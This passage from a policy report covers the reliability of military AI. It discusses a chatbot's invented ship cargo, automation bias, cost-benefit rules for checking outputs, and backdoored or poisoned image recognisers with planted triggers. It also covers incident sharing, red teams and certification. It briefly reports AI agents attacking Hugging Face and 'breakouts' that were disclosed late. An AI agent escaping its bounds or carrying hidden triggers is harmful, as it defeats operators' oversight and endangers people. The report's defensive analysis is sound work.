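The analyst should have caught the error but didn't. The second use of AI then removed a clue that might have made someone else suspicious. Readers are more likely to ask where information came from when they see it in a chat window than in a standard intelligence report, because an analyst has usually asked already before it appears in a report. A commander would have learned nothing more about the cargo by rereading the report carefully.

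The officials who stopped the operation went back to the intelligence behind the report, which took no special tools or knowledge of how chatbots work. But they did so only shortly before the boarding, and Schuler's account doesn't explain why. They may have been following a required step or acting on one officer's hunch, and a force can plan on this check happening only if it is required.

For air strikes, the equivalent step is optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes "target vetting", in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the targets before the strikes on Iran. Two House Democrats wrote in a letter, reported in FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use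 to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, that one American strike hit an Iranian elementary school and killed 123 children. They cited the strike and the ship incident as examples of AI misuse and requested a White House briefing by 11 November.

A rule that a human must approve every action has to state what the human must look at. Approval alone would not have helped with the ship, because several people had already approved the preparations. Before any aircraft take off for a boarding or a strike, someone other than the analyst should read at least one piece of original evidence that has not passed through the chatbot, such as the manifest.

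### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were especially prone to it, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some officials said the technology put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster, and one source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. These are insiders' impressions, and they don't show how often analysts accept a wrong answer or whether older analysts do better.

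Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest experiment on the question in a national security setting. Horowitz and Kahn gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. Participants could use advice from a human or an AI system, which some versions of the task described as highly competent. Horowitz and Kahn then compared participants' willingness to follow the advice with their knowledge of AI.

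People who knew least were slightly averse to the AI. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and how the adviser was described also affected how much they relied on the AI.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could do harm by moving them from mild suspicion to overconfidence. It is far from certain that it does, because the participants were ordinary adults, nobody's life depended on their answers, and no enemy was trying to fool them. Officers have training and a chain of command, which could make them either more careful or more deferential.

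Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how well it performs. To measure it, a force needs to know how often its own staff accept the system's correct outputs and how often they accept its wrong ones. Overall accuracy does not separate the two. An analyst who accepts every output from a recogniser that is right 99% of the time will also be right 99% of the time, which looks excellent, but will still accept the wrong outputs when an enemy starts choosing the errors.

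*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People pay less attention to a system that rarely fails, and they lose the skill they would need to notice a failure.

A more accurate image recogniser can still let more errors through if analysts check its output less carefully. If an old recogniser mislabels 10% of pictures and wary analysts catch 95% of its errors, 0.5% of pictures stay mislabelled. If a new one mislabels only 1%, that figure falls to 0.2% when analysts catch 80% of its errors, but rises to 0.6% when they relax and catch only 40%. In this example, the new recogniser is an improvement as long as analysts catch more than half of its errors.

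A backdoor changes this calculation because it lets the enemy add errors that don't become rarer as the recogniser improves. If analysts are as good at spotting these errors as ordinary ones, wary analysts would miss 5% of them and relaxed analysts 60%. Analysts relax when the recogniser performs well, so an enemy planning to use a backdoor benefits from every month of good performance.

### Plans and predictions

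Pfaff accepts that reliability is a sensible test for software that identifies vehicles or describes current conditions, since people can in principle verify its outputs and retrain it if they are wrong. He rejects that test for systems that generate plans, predict what the enemy will do or recommend actions, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have worked by coincidence. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. More data helps with a puzzle, but a commander facing a mystery has to act without learning whether the assessment was correct.

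For mysteries, Pfaff wants staff to judge whether people and software together fit the situation. He divides fit into three functions. Representation concerns whether the system picks out and presents the relevant facts, inference concerns whether it offers plausible explanations rather than chance correlations, and adaptation concerns whether it revises those explanations in response to feedback.

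If a planning program recommends the northern of two roads, staff could check whether its map accounts for the bridge that flooded last week. If the plan assumes that the enemy's reserves will stay in the south, they could ask what would have to be true for that to happen and look for evidence against it. They could then enter a scout's report of reserves moving north and see whether the recommendation changes. Pfaff would have them repeat such checks in every planning cycle and watch for signs that the system's picture of the situation is diverging from events.

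This is good advice for a staff that might otherwise ask only for an accuracy figure. But Pfaff gives no threshold below which a system is unfit, so two competent staffs could reach opposite verdicts on the same program. He also separates reliability from fit too sharply. If a program predicts that a brigade will cross a river by Thursday, staff can check by Friday whether it was right. If it gives a 70% probability to each of 100 such predictions, about 70 should come true, and staff can reject a program for which only 40 do. War offers fewer comparable cases than weather forecasting, and the enemy may change its plans on seeing the response, so the record will be limited, though still better than none.

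The ship incident shows that how far to rely on AI depends on the question rather than the type of software. The chatbot was the kind of AI that worries Pfaff, but the cargo was a puzzle with a right answer that someone could look up. Most plans contain many such puzzles, including fuel stocks, distances and the state of bridges. Staff can verify those first and save their judgement for enemy intentions.

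Adaptation also carries a risk that Pfaff does not discuss in his commentary. If a system quickly revises its picture in response to feedback, an enemy who can stage that feedback can quickly mislead it. Pfaff compares a good system to a predator, which needs to catch only enough of its prey to survive, but a force that sends one column down a mined road may not get the chance to learn from the mistake.

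### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, since the point of the software is to save time. A simple rule compares the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let L be the cost of acting on a wrong output, c the cost of a check and p the probability that this output is wrong. Acting unchecked costs pL on average. A check that always finds the error costs c, so staff should check when

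p > c/L

If an error causes a loss of 100 and a check causes a loss of 2, staff should check when the chance of error is above 2%. If ordinary errors occur 1% of the time, acting unchecked causes an average loss of 1, which is less than the loss from checking, so staff should go ahead. If there is also a 2% chance that a backdoor fires in this case, the chance that something is wrong rises to 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 2.98%. The average loss from acting unchecked is then 2.98, so staff should check.

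Real checks miss some errors. A check that catches a share r of errors is worth making only when rpL > c, and r may be very different for accidents and sabotage. The table compares four choices in the backdoor case.

| Choice | Ordinary errors caught | Backdoor errors caught | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act unchecked | 0% | 0% | 2.98 |
| Ask a second recogniser trained on the same poisoned data | 90% | 0% | 4.10 |
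| Ask an analyst to examine an independent source | 90% | 90% | 2.30 |
| Make a perfect check | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |

The second recogniser is worse than no check, because staff spend resources on it and the backdoor errors still get through. Under the rule, a check is therefore worthwhile only if it can detect the kind of error that staff are worried about.

Different people have to supply the numbers. Testers provide the ordinary error rate, which has the best evidence behind it, though it may be too low for new terrain or weather. The unit knows how much time and staff a check takes and which opportunities it might miss as a result. The commander has to decide how serious an error would be, or political leaders do when the error might be boarding another nuclear power's ship. Intelligence officers and technical specialists have to estimate the chance of a backdoor, which is largely a guess.

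Staff can at least break the guess into parts. In the earlier example, a model from a supplier under serious suspicion still had a 4% chance of containing a backdoor after passing inspection. If staff think there is a 50% chance that the enemy has put the trigger in this particular scene, and assume that the trigger always works, the chance that a backdoor has been activated is 4% × 50%, or 2%. For the model from an ordinary supplier, which had about a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor after passing, the same reasoning gives 0.05%, and staff should act without checking.

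In this example, staff only need to judge whether the chance of a backdoor is above or below about 1%, because that is where the decision changes. Guessing too low is also worse than guessing too high. If there is no backdoor, a check wastes 1. If the true chance is 10%, acting without a check loses 10.9 on average, almost 9 more than checking. Checking is therefore the safer choice when specialists can't agree whether the chance is above 1%.

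Under the rule, staff should always check what a chatbot says about the Chinese ship's cargo, and they hardly need to estimate the chance of a backdoor to decide this. If a mistaken boarding is a hundred times worse than the error in the example and a check takes the same effort, the threshold for checking falls from 2% to 0.02%, or one error in 5,000 cases. Nobody could credibly claim that a chatbot is wrong about a ship's cargo less often than that.

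Missile defence is the opposite case. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide may lose the battery while it checks, so c can be nearly as large as L, and under the rule the crew would act on outputs that are quite likely to be wrong. A more accurate calculation would not remove that risk, so commanders have to decide in advance when the system may fire and whether friendly aircraft will be flying near it at the time.

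The rule also treats each case separately, whereas a backdoor would affect every marked vehicle in the same battle. A commander who could survive one ambush but not ten should therefore check more often than the averages suggest. A single check can also reveal more than one error. If an analyst finds a tank with an odd pattern on it where the recogniser reported an empty road, the staff has reason to re-examine every other road. There are far too many "no vehicle" outputs to check individually, so analysts should examine a random sample and every road that friendly troops are about to use.

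### Making people distrust a sound system

An enemy may gain as much by damaging trust in a system as by damaging the system itself. *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics* (Thompson, 2021), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, explores how American forces might damage an adversary's trust in its AI. Thompson, a Marine captain, reasons that a unit gains speed by working with AI, but that if its members lose trust in the AI, they will either monitor it so closely that they lose this advantage or stop using it.

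Thompson sorts the influences on trust into rational, affective and normative ones. Only the rational influences depend on whether the system deserves trust. The others work through people's feelings and their sense of what is proper or expected. People often judge by mental shortcuts, replacing a hard question with an easier one without noticing. Few operators can say how likely a recogniser is to be wrong today, so they may instead judge it by how comfortable they feel with it. An enemy who influences that feeling can change how much the unit relies on the recogniser without tampering with any software.

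The same substitution can produce unjustified trust, and the ship incident looks like an accidental case. The report's standard format gave readers a familiar reason to believe it, but the format had no bearing on whether the chatbot was right about the cargo.

Thompson's argument is theoretical, and it is unclear whether such an operation would succeed against a trained unit. Still, it would need few resources, which is a reason to take it seriously. The poison Conti describes would demoralise an enemy that discovered it, but a false rumour of poisoning could have the same effect. An attacker might leak a forged inspection report, circulate footage of one embarrassing mistake, or claim to have planted a backdoor years ago.

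An enemy can exploit the checking rule itself to slow a unit down without altering any pictures. Suppose a staff handles 300 outputs a day and normally acts on them unchecked. A rumour persuades the staff that each output has a 2% chance of being sabotaged, so it starts checking all of them. At ten minutes per check, this takes 50 hours of work a day.

How well a staff can answer a rumour depends on what the rumour claims. If the claim is that the recogniser now misses one launcher in ten, analysts can test it on 30 launchers whose positions they already know. A recogniser that really missed one in ten would find all 30 only about 4% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence that the rumour is false. If the rumour names a trigger, analysts can paint it on a lorry and see how the recogniser responds. A clever enemy would instead spread a rumour of an unnamed trigger, because ordinary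 tests cannot refute it, however many are run.

In that case, the staff should go back to the evidence for its original estimate. An anonymous claim adds little to the evidence about who supplied the model and what inspectors found, because an enemy would make the claim whether or not it was true. Documents showing that a named engineer had access to the training data would add more. A force can also decide in peacetime who may raise the estimate and on what grounds, so that a frightening video is not enough to raise it. To keep the response proportionate, the staff can check 30 of the 300 outputs, which takes five hours instead of 50. This sample should expose a fault that affects many outputs, though it could easily miss a rare one.

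### Watching for drift and attack

Once a system is in service, nobody knows the right answer for most of its inputs, so staff can't keep calculating a test score. They often monitor its outputs instead. For example, a recogniser might label about 5% of 2,000 vehicles a day as launchers, which is about 100. Chance would usually move that count by no more than about 20, so it would rarely trigger an alarm set to sound below 70 or above 130.

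Such an alarm catches a broken camera or a failed update, but it would miss a backdoor that hid ten launchers a day, because a count of 90 is well within the normal range and the true number varies as the enemy moves launchers. A small set of independent observations is far more informative. If patrols find 20 launchers in a week and the recogniser has missed six of them, after missing only 1% in tests, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Staff should separately check how often operators overrule the system, since a sudden change may mean that the system has changed or that someone has manipulated the operators' trust.

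Staff cannot tell from an abnormal result alone whether drift or an attack caused it, and a patient enemy can make an attack as gradual as drift. To distinguish the two, they can save the inputs on which the system failed and rerun them with controlled changes.

| What staff find | Most likely explanation | What they should suspect as well |
|---|---|---|
| Errors grow on recent pictures of all vehicle types, in step with snow or new camouflage | Drift | Poor labels on recent pictures |
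| The previous version handles the failed pictures correctly | A fault in the latest update | Poisoned retraining data |
| The errors disappear when an analyst digitally covers one marking | A trigger | A natural weakness that the enemy has discovered |
| Errors cluster in places and hours that suit enemy operations | Deliberate deception | Weather or light that both sides were waiting for |

Distinguishing drift from an attack matters most when the force repairs the system. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data. If an enemy has poisoned that data, retraining will strengthen the attack while staff believe they have fixed the problem. When staff can't tell drift from an attack, they should retrain only on data that people have labelled from independent evidence, and exclude the suspect system's own outputs.

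### What to fall back on

A unit that stops trusting a system needs something else to use that day. The quickest replacement is often the previous version of the model. Staff need to have kept its parameters, its test results and the matching software that prepares its inputs, all with valid signatures. They also need a record of when the suspect data or update arrived, so that they can choose a version from before then.

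An older version will usually be less accurate, and the checking rule helps to compare it with the current one. In the worked example, acting on the current version's output unchecked has an expected loss of 2.98 per decision, including the loss from the suspected backdoor. An older version that is wrong 1.5% of the time has an expected loss of 1.5, so switching to it is better than either trusting or checking the current version. This assumes that the older version is clean. If the backdoor was in the original base model, every version has it, and the unit loses accuracy by switching without gaining any protection. Further training might remove the backdoor, but it is slower and may not work.

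An independent source, such as a patrol, a radar with separately trained software or an analyst who looks at raw imagery, protects against that possibility. The unit has to keep using this source while the main system works well, even though a budget office will then question paying for both. Patrols also produce the observations that monitoring depends on.

As a last resort, analysts can do the work by hand, but few units could do all of it this way. If a recogniser sorts 1,000 pictures an hour and each of five analysts can examine 40, the team can cover 200. Someone has to decide beforehand which fifth of the pictures matters most, perhaps those of the roads that friendly troops will use in the next six hours. Commanders then have to slow the operation to the analysts' pace or accept that they are acting on pictures nobody has examined.

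Pfaff warns that reliance on AI can also erode cognitive skills until people can't recover them quickly enough when they need them. A unit that switches off its recogniser one day a month will work more slowly that day, but it will learn how much it can do without the recogniser.

### Rehearsing with wrong outputs

Hershkovitz advises those in charge of a mission to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under uncertainty. In the INSS memorandum, he recommends exercises that test how analysts and decision-makers behave when AI outputs are plausible but unreliable. He also identifies a gap in current research on how to manage analysts' confidence in a degraded system, so forces that run such exercises will have to devise some of the methods themselves.

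An exercise based on the ship incident could begin with a false chatbot answer about a cargo, written up in the standard format with a reference to a genuine manifest. Organisers would record who first opened the manifest, how long that took and what actions the force had already started. They could then repeat the exercise with a rule that someone must read an original source before aircraft launch, and measure how much earlier the staff stopped the operation.

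For routine work, organisers could mix 20 wrong outputs with 380 correct ones on a training network. If analysts catch 12 of the 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Several teams would have to take part to show that a new procedure worked. The wrong outputs should include some that favour the enemy, such as a road shown as empty when a tank is waiting there, because people find it harder to question something that isn't on the screen.

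Organisers should also count how many of the 380 correct outputs analysts reject. A team that rejects everything will catch all 20 errors but be useless in battle. Rewarding only suspicion would train analysts to do what an enemy following Thompson's approach wants. In some rounds, the system should therefore be sound and the only attack should be a rumour, so that staff have to decide how much checking the rumour deserves.

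The results will probably overstate how well staff catch errors in normal use, because one output in 20 is wrong in this exercise, against one in 100 in the earlier example, and people look harder when they expect to find errors. Organisers can reduce the effect by spreading the wrong outputs over weeks of ordinary training without announcing them. They should keep all these outputs off the live network and out of the data for the next retraining, or the exercise will become a source of poisoned data.

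## What forces, suppliers and allies can do together

A unit can learn about its own staff from exercises, but it may never see enough of a real attack to recognise it. Suppose 40 units use the same vehicle recogniser. In one month, each unit finds six vehicles that the recogniser missed, one of which has a white chevron on its side. If 1% of all vehicles carry a chevron, about one unit in 17 would find at least one among its six by chance, so no unit has much reason for suspicion. On a combined list, the chevron appears on 40 of 240 missed vehicles, when only two or three would be expected by chance. An analyst with that list could identify the probable trigger in an afternoon.

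Attackers also have good reason to reuse their work. Someone who has poisoned a public dataset or a popular base model can use it against everyone who builds on it, so one victim could often warn others.

Suppliers can't manage alone either. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate that an AI company could protect itself against moderately skilled attackers within about a year, and against highly skilled ones in two or three. Protection against a state with a billion-dollar budget would take at least five years and need government help, because it involves counterintelligence and physically isolated sites. The more than 20 leaders and experts they interviewed and surveyed ranked sharing information and incidents as the second most important priority, after a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage. At present, companies often don't learn about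 a failure another company has discovered until it happens to them.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

In April 1976, NASA began running a confidential safety reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) presents it as a model for encouraging reports, and notes that aviation schemes also offer limited immunity from enforcement. NASA cannot punish pilots, and its staff remove names before passing on what they learn. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules usually escape a penalty, but the protection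 does not cover crimes or accidents.

*Beyond Training* (2026) also recommends following aviation's practice of keeping investigators separate from both the airlines and the regulator. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

The same reasoning applies to an intelligence staff. An analyst who notices an hour too late that a chatbot invented a ship's cargo has good reason to keep quiet if the only person to tell is the officer who writes their appraisal. A confidential channel outside the chain of command would make it easier to speak up. The force would have to pay staff who can investigate the reports, and a few careless analysts would escape discipline.

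The evidence that such reporting works is good but not precise. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that people attribute much of aviation's safety gains to shared databases. But engines, radar and training improved over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting. The TWA crash does show how a warning kept inside one organisation can fail to prevent the next accident.

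AI has similar databases, but they are much weaker. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, they cover many industries and lack aviation's specialist investigators. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) adds that two prominent ones, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, are voluntary and use different definitions. Public databases also depend heavily on press coverage, which military near misses will seldom receive.

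In October 2024 MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, launched the AI Incident Sharing initiative, which is closer to the aviation model. More than a dozen companies helped to set it up. Members report attacks on AI systems, and MITRE removes identifying details before sending the reports to other members. A bank can therefore warn a software company about a new attack without revealing that it was the victim. Reporting is voluntary, however, and American law gives members uncertain protection when they report.

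### The American sharing centre

In July 2025, the White House proposed an information-sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC. Similar centres already circulate warnings among banks, hospitals and water companies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, a standards centre in the Commerce Department and the White House's cyber office to set up the AI-ISAC. Seven months later, the centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

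IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres instead. That would be quicker and would prevent duplication, which government officials also want to avoid. Gekker and colleagues object that existing channels do not consistently capture AI incidents or remove sensitive details before competing companies see them. An existing centre could probably fix both problems by hiring specialists, so a new institution is not the only option.

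Other parts of the American system are voluntary. A playbook from CISA (2025), the civilian cyber-defence agency in the Department of Homeland Security, explains how companies can report AI incidents and what the agency will do with the reports. In November 2026, the White House's AI task force was still discussing national standards for developers to report safety incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* names Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as the task force's vice chair. Earlier that month, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the task force did not include CISA. Experts told him that without the agency, the task force might struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

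Voluntary disclosure has often been slow. CNA reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further breakouts that had happened weeks or months earlier, and disclosed some only once independent researchers had discovered them.

Companies fear that a candid report will be used against them in a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them some protection against this, and against antitrust claims and public-records requests. The law lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. According to CNA, it was due to expire again in December 2026. When it first lapsed, some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not commit to it, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Homeland Security has also revived a council in which companies and officials discuss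 threats, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that its new charter leaves out the old council's liability protection. American companies therefore can't be sure they will still be protected next year, although American pilots have had much the same protection since the 1970s.

A report also has to contain enough detail for someone else to investigate the incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, who pointed out that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure. A report on a recogniser or chatbot should therefore include the exact input, the model version, its settings and any connected systems. Participants also discussed contracts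 that oblige suppliers to notify customers of incidents. This is one of the easiest measures for a force to adopt, because it can write such a clause into its next purchase without waiting for Congress or a new centre.

### Red teams and certificates

A red team attacks a system on behalf of its owner or buyer to find weaknesses before an enemy does. It should be independent of the programme it tests, so that its members don't lose a bonus or promotion for reporting a bad result. Reese and colleagues, reporting on the TrojAI programme, recommend that organisations use a dedicated AI red team or a certification body before deploying a model in a critical system.

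Government teams have secret intelligence and offensive tools, so they can do things that commercial teams can't. But a government team may have to reveal some of its methods to the company it is helping, and the company has to let the government into its networks. Several American agencies already work together on testing models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that includes the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency. The group covers models' national security capabilities and risks in general, so hidden behaviour is at most part of its work.

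The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier red teams second among their priorities for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and two of them co-founded it. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether the authors' interests had influenced the recommendations. The advice rests on expert opinion and may well be sound, but nobody has compared breaches at organisations that did and did not follow it.

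Certification makes testing a condition of sale. An older proposal, the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, would require suppliers to meet certain security practices before selling AI to the government. It is based on the scheme that makes businesses protect payment-card data. Suppliers would have a strong reason to comply because they could otherwise lose government contracts. But a company can follow every required practice and still deliver a model with a backdoor, so the certificate would cover only the supplier's conduct.

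Existing military certification was built for conventional systems and offers little clarity on how to measure the failures peculiar to AI, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). A missile stays much the same after certification, but every retraining produces a different recogniser. A recogniser's certificate should therefore name one version and expire when the force changes that version.

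Buyers can also test the certifier. Suppose a force makes 20 models with different kinds of backdoors and submits them under false names among ordinary models. If the certifier catches 18, its catch rate on such models is probably between 68% and 99%. This range is wide but far more informative than the certifier's reputation. The force should also count how many ordinary models the certifier wrongly rejects, because a certifier that rejected every model would catch all 20.

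### Shared tests that nobody can study

TrojAI withheld its test models from the competing teams, but it published example models and a leaderboard because IARPA wanted researchers outside the funded teams to take part. Reese and colleagues admit that fewer did than they had hoped, although researchers around the world used the published models in their own work. The funded teams put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors for each round. Outsiders would have had to do the same without pay to compete, which may be one reason more did not take part.

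The programme's analysts found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, presumably because different teams make different mistakes. Allies that take part could expect a similar gain from pooling their tools. But stacking several detectors did not reliably help on a second set of models that NIST had held back, so combinations also need sealed tests.

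A sealed set loses value with use because every score reveals a little information. A program that guesses at random whether each of 12 models has a backdoor has only a 1.9% chance of getting at least 10 right. Among 100 such programs, there is an 86% chance that at least one will do that well and look like a good detector. The owner has to limit submissions or keep making new models, and Reese and colleagues report that good reference models became harder to produce as models grew larger.

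Allies could share the cost of testing backdoor detectors without showing one another their equipment. Each would plant backdoors in a few models like those it uses, keep them on its own isolated computers and run the other allies' detectors on them. The Netherlands might then learn that its detector fails on Norwegian infrared recognition models without receiving any of the models.

### Common standards and the pressure to hurry

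Standards matter most to allies that share a picture of the battlefield, because one country's poisoned recognition model can make a launcher that doesn't exist appear on another country's map.

Britain's November 2024 directive, JSP 936, applies to the Ministry of Defence's own AI work, and to suppliers mainly through their contracts. It sets rules on staff, design and assessment, and a process for assessing ethical risks. A general duty to keep assessing a system leaves much to each project's judgement, including which attacks to test for.

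NATO agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability. It later set up a review board, which began work on a certification standard. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO called for a network of testing facilities across the alliance. It generally relies on its members to carry out such commitments, so two members that agree on the principles may still test a recogniser differently.

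The United States has gone further on data poisoning. Its defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, which must address data poisoning among other risks. The effect will depend on what the Pentagon puts into its contracts and whether anyone checks that suppliers comply.

Other American decisions have the opposite effect. In May 2025, Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office from 94 to 46. The office oversees tests of weapons in realistic conditions and reports on them to Congress. Hegseth said that it duplicated other work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run their own tests, but the independent office exists because they also want the systems they test to succeed.

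In January 2026, Hegseth issued the Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy. The Hindustan Times, drawing on a CNN report, quotes his promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The strategy aims to give the armed forces new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it created a board that can waive many internal rules, including some on testing. ChatGPT went through months of security tests before the Pentagon approved it for general use, so 30 days would be much faster.

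CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, with no common standard for how staff verify the results. One former senior official called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, several agencies may be using the same model under different names, and one that found a fault in it would not think to warn the others.

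The case for speed is serious, because delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new recogniser finds 90 of every 100 enemy launchers and tired analysts find 60. If there is a 1% chance that the recogniser has a backdoor that hides every launcher, a force that fields it unchecked will still find 89 on average. A force that waits six months for an inspection will miss about 29 more launchers in every 100 during that time. Soldiers who can't get an approved tool may use an unapproved one. And a force that can introduce a new model within 30 days should be able to replace a poisoned one just as fast.

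Those averages justify speed only when a backdoor is unlikely and the force could survive the backdoor being used. If the supplier is under suspicion, the chance of a backdoor might be 30%, which would lower the average to 63 launchers, hardly better than the analysts manage. An enemy would also save the backdoor for an important battle, when it would blind every unit using the recogniser at once. A sensible compromise is to field new models quickly for work such as drafting and sorting, but to keep the analysts working alongside a new recogniser and finish inspecting it before anyone relies on it alone.

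Sharing can make inspections faster too. If five allies divide a ten-week inspection, they may finish in two or three weeks. But if one of them misses a backdoor in its part, all five will field it, so at least two should independently repeat the most important tests.

### Agreements between rival states

States that do not trust each other can still take small steps to make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, and Cold War examples include crisis hotlines and rules for warships that meet at sea. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop where participants from AI companies, government and universities proposed similar measures for AI, including hotlines, incident sharing, joint red-team exercises and shared datasets for testing.

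Such measures are usually voluntary, so states can adopt them quickly and drop them easily. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that states dislike agreements that reveal what their forces can do. They reply that research on safety is largely separate from research on performance, so rivals can cooperate on safety without giving away their work on performance. This works for a hotline or a common vocabulary, but less well for backdoor detectors, because a rival who has the detector can keep adjusting a backdoor until the detector misses it.

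Governments have agreed to several general texts on military AI. Three came from summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in the Netherlands.

| Text | Who supported it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Calls for responsible development and use |
| Political Declaration on military AI, launched by the US in February 2023 | 58 states by November 2024, without China or Russia | Asks for rigorous testing, trained users and the ability to switch off a failing system |
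| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the US but not China | Sets out principles on law, human responsibility and risk |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | 159 states in favour, with Russia and North Korea against | Affirms that international law applies and invites states to submit their views |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the US or China | Commits its signatories to a set of principles on military AI |

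None of these texts is legally binding, and none contains a promise not to poison another state's data. A state that follows the Political Declaration's advice on testing may detect some poisoning, but only as a by-product. Support for the summit texts has also narrowed. The United States and China joined the first but not the latest. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that governments fear losing an advantage if they regulate their own forces and their rivals do not, which explains part of the reluctance.

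A ban on poisoning would be very hard to enforce, because inspectors can't count backdoors the way they count missiles and a poisoner can always deny responsibility. States might more easily promise to leave medical and humanitarian datasets alone, since they would give up little military advantage. If a poisoned system fired on a neighbour's patrol, its owner could use a hotline to say at once that the attack was unintended. The neighbour couldn't verify this immediately and might suspect an excuse, but it would have a reason to wait before firing back.

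### Whether sharing helps the enemy

The main objection to sharing weaknesses is that an enemy could learn of them and exploit them. If a force tells 30 allies that a recogniser cannot detect vehicles with a white chevron, the enemy may find out and paint chevrons on its own vehicles. Gekker and colleagues accept that a sharing centre would itself be a valuable target, and recommend strict rules on access and heavy protection for its systems. An enemy might also send the centre false reports about a sound system, since a rumour would be much more convincing if the centre repeated it. The centre's staff should therefore try to reproduce a fault before they issue a warning, or mark the warning as unconfirmed.

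How much a leak would help the enemy depends on whether it already knows about the weakness. If the enemy planted the chevron backdoor, it knows the trigger and would learn from a leak only that someone has found it. It might then use the backdoor early or try another. If the weakness is natural, the enemy could learn about it from the leak.

A rough calculation shows when a warning is worth the risk. Suppose that the allies would otherwise keep using the faulty recogniser for 12 months, and that a warning would let them fix it in three. If each of the 30 has an independent 1% chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Let a be the chance that the enemy knows about the weakness anyway. If a leak happens at once, a warning reduces the expected time that each ally faces an informed enemy when

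3 × (a + 0.26(1 − a)) < 12a

This holds when a is above about 8%. For a planted backdoor, a is 100%, and the warning cuts the exposure from 12 months to three. For a natural weakness that the enemy would hardly ever find, silence may be safer. If the allies need the full 12 months to fix the recogniser even after a warning, telling them about a natural weakness can only add to the risk. The case for sharing therefore depends heavily on whether the recipients can act on the warning.

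Delayed disclosure is the usual way to handle flaws in ordinary software. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a repair, and the public learns of the flaw later. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. In July 2026, the White House added Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws discovered with AI. The Pentagon is one of the departments behind Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the clearinghouse validates reports, removes duplicates and discloses the flaws through the center's platform. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), participation is voluntary and it is uncertain which legal protections cover a submission.

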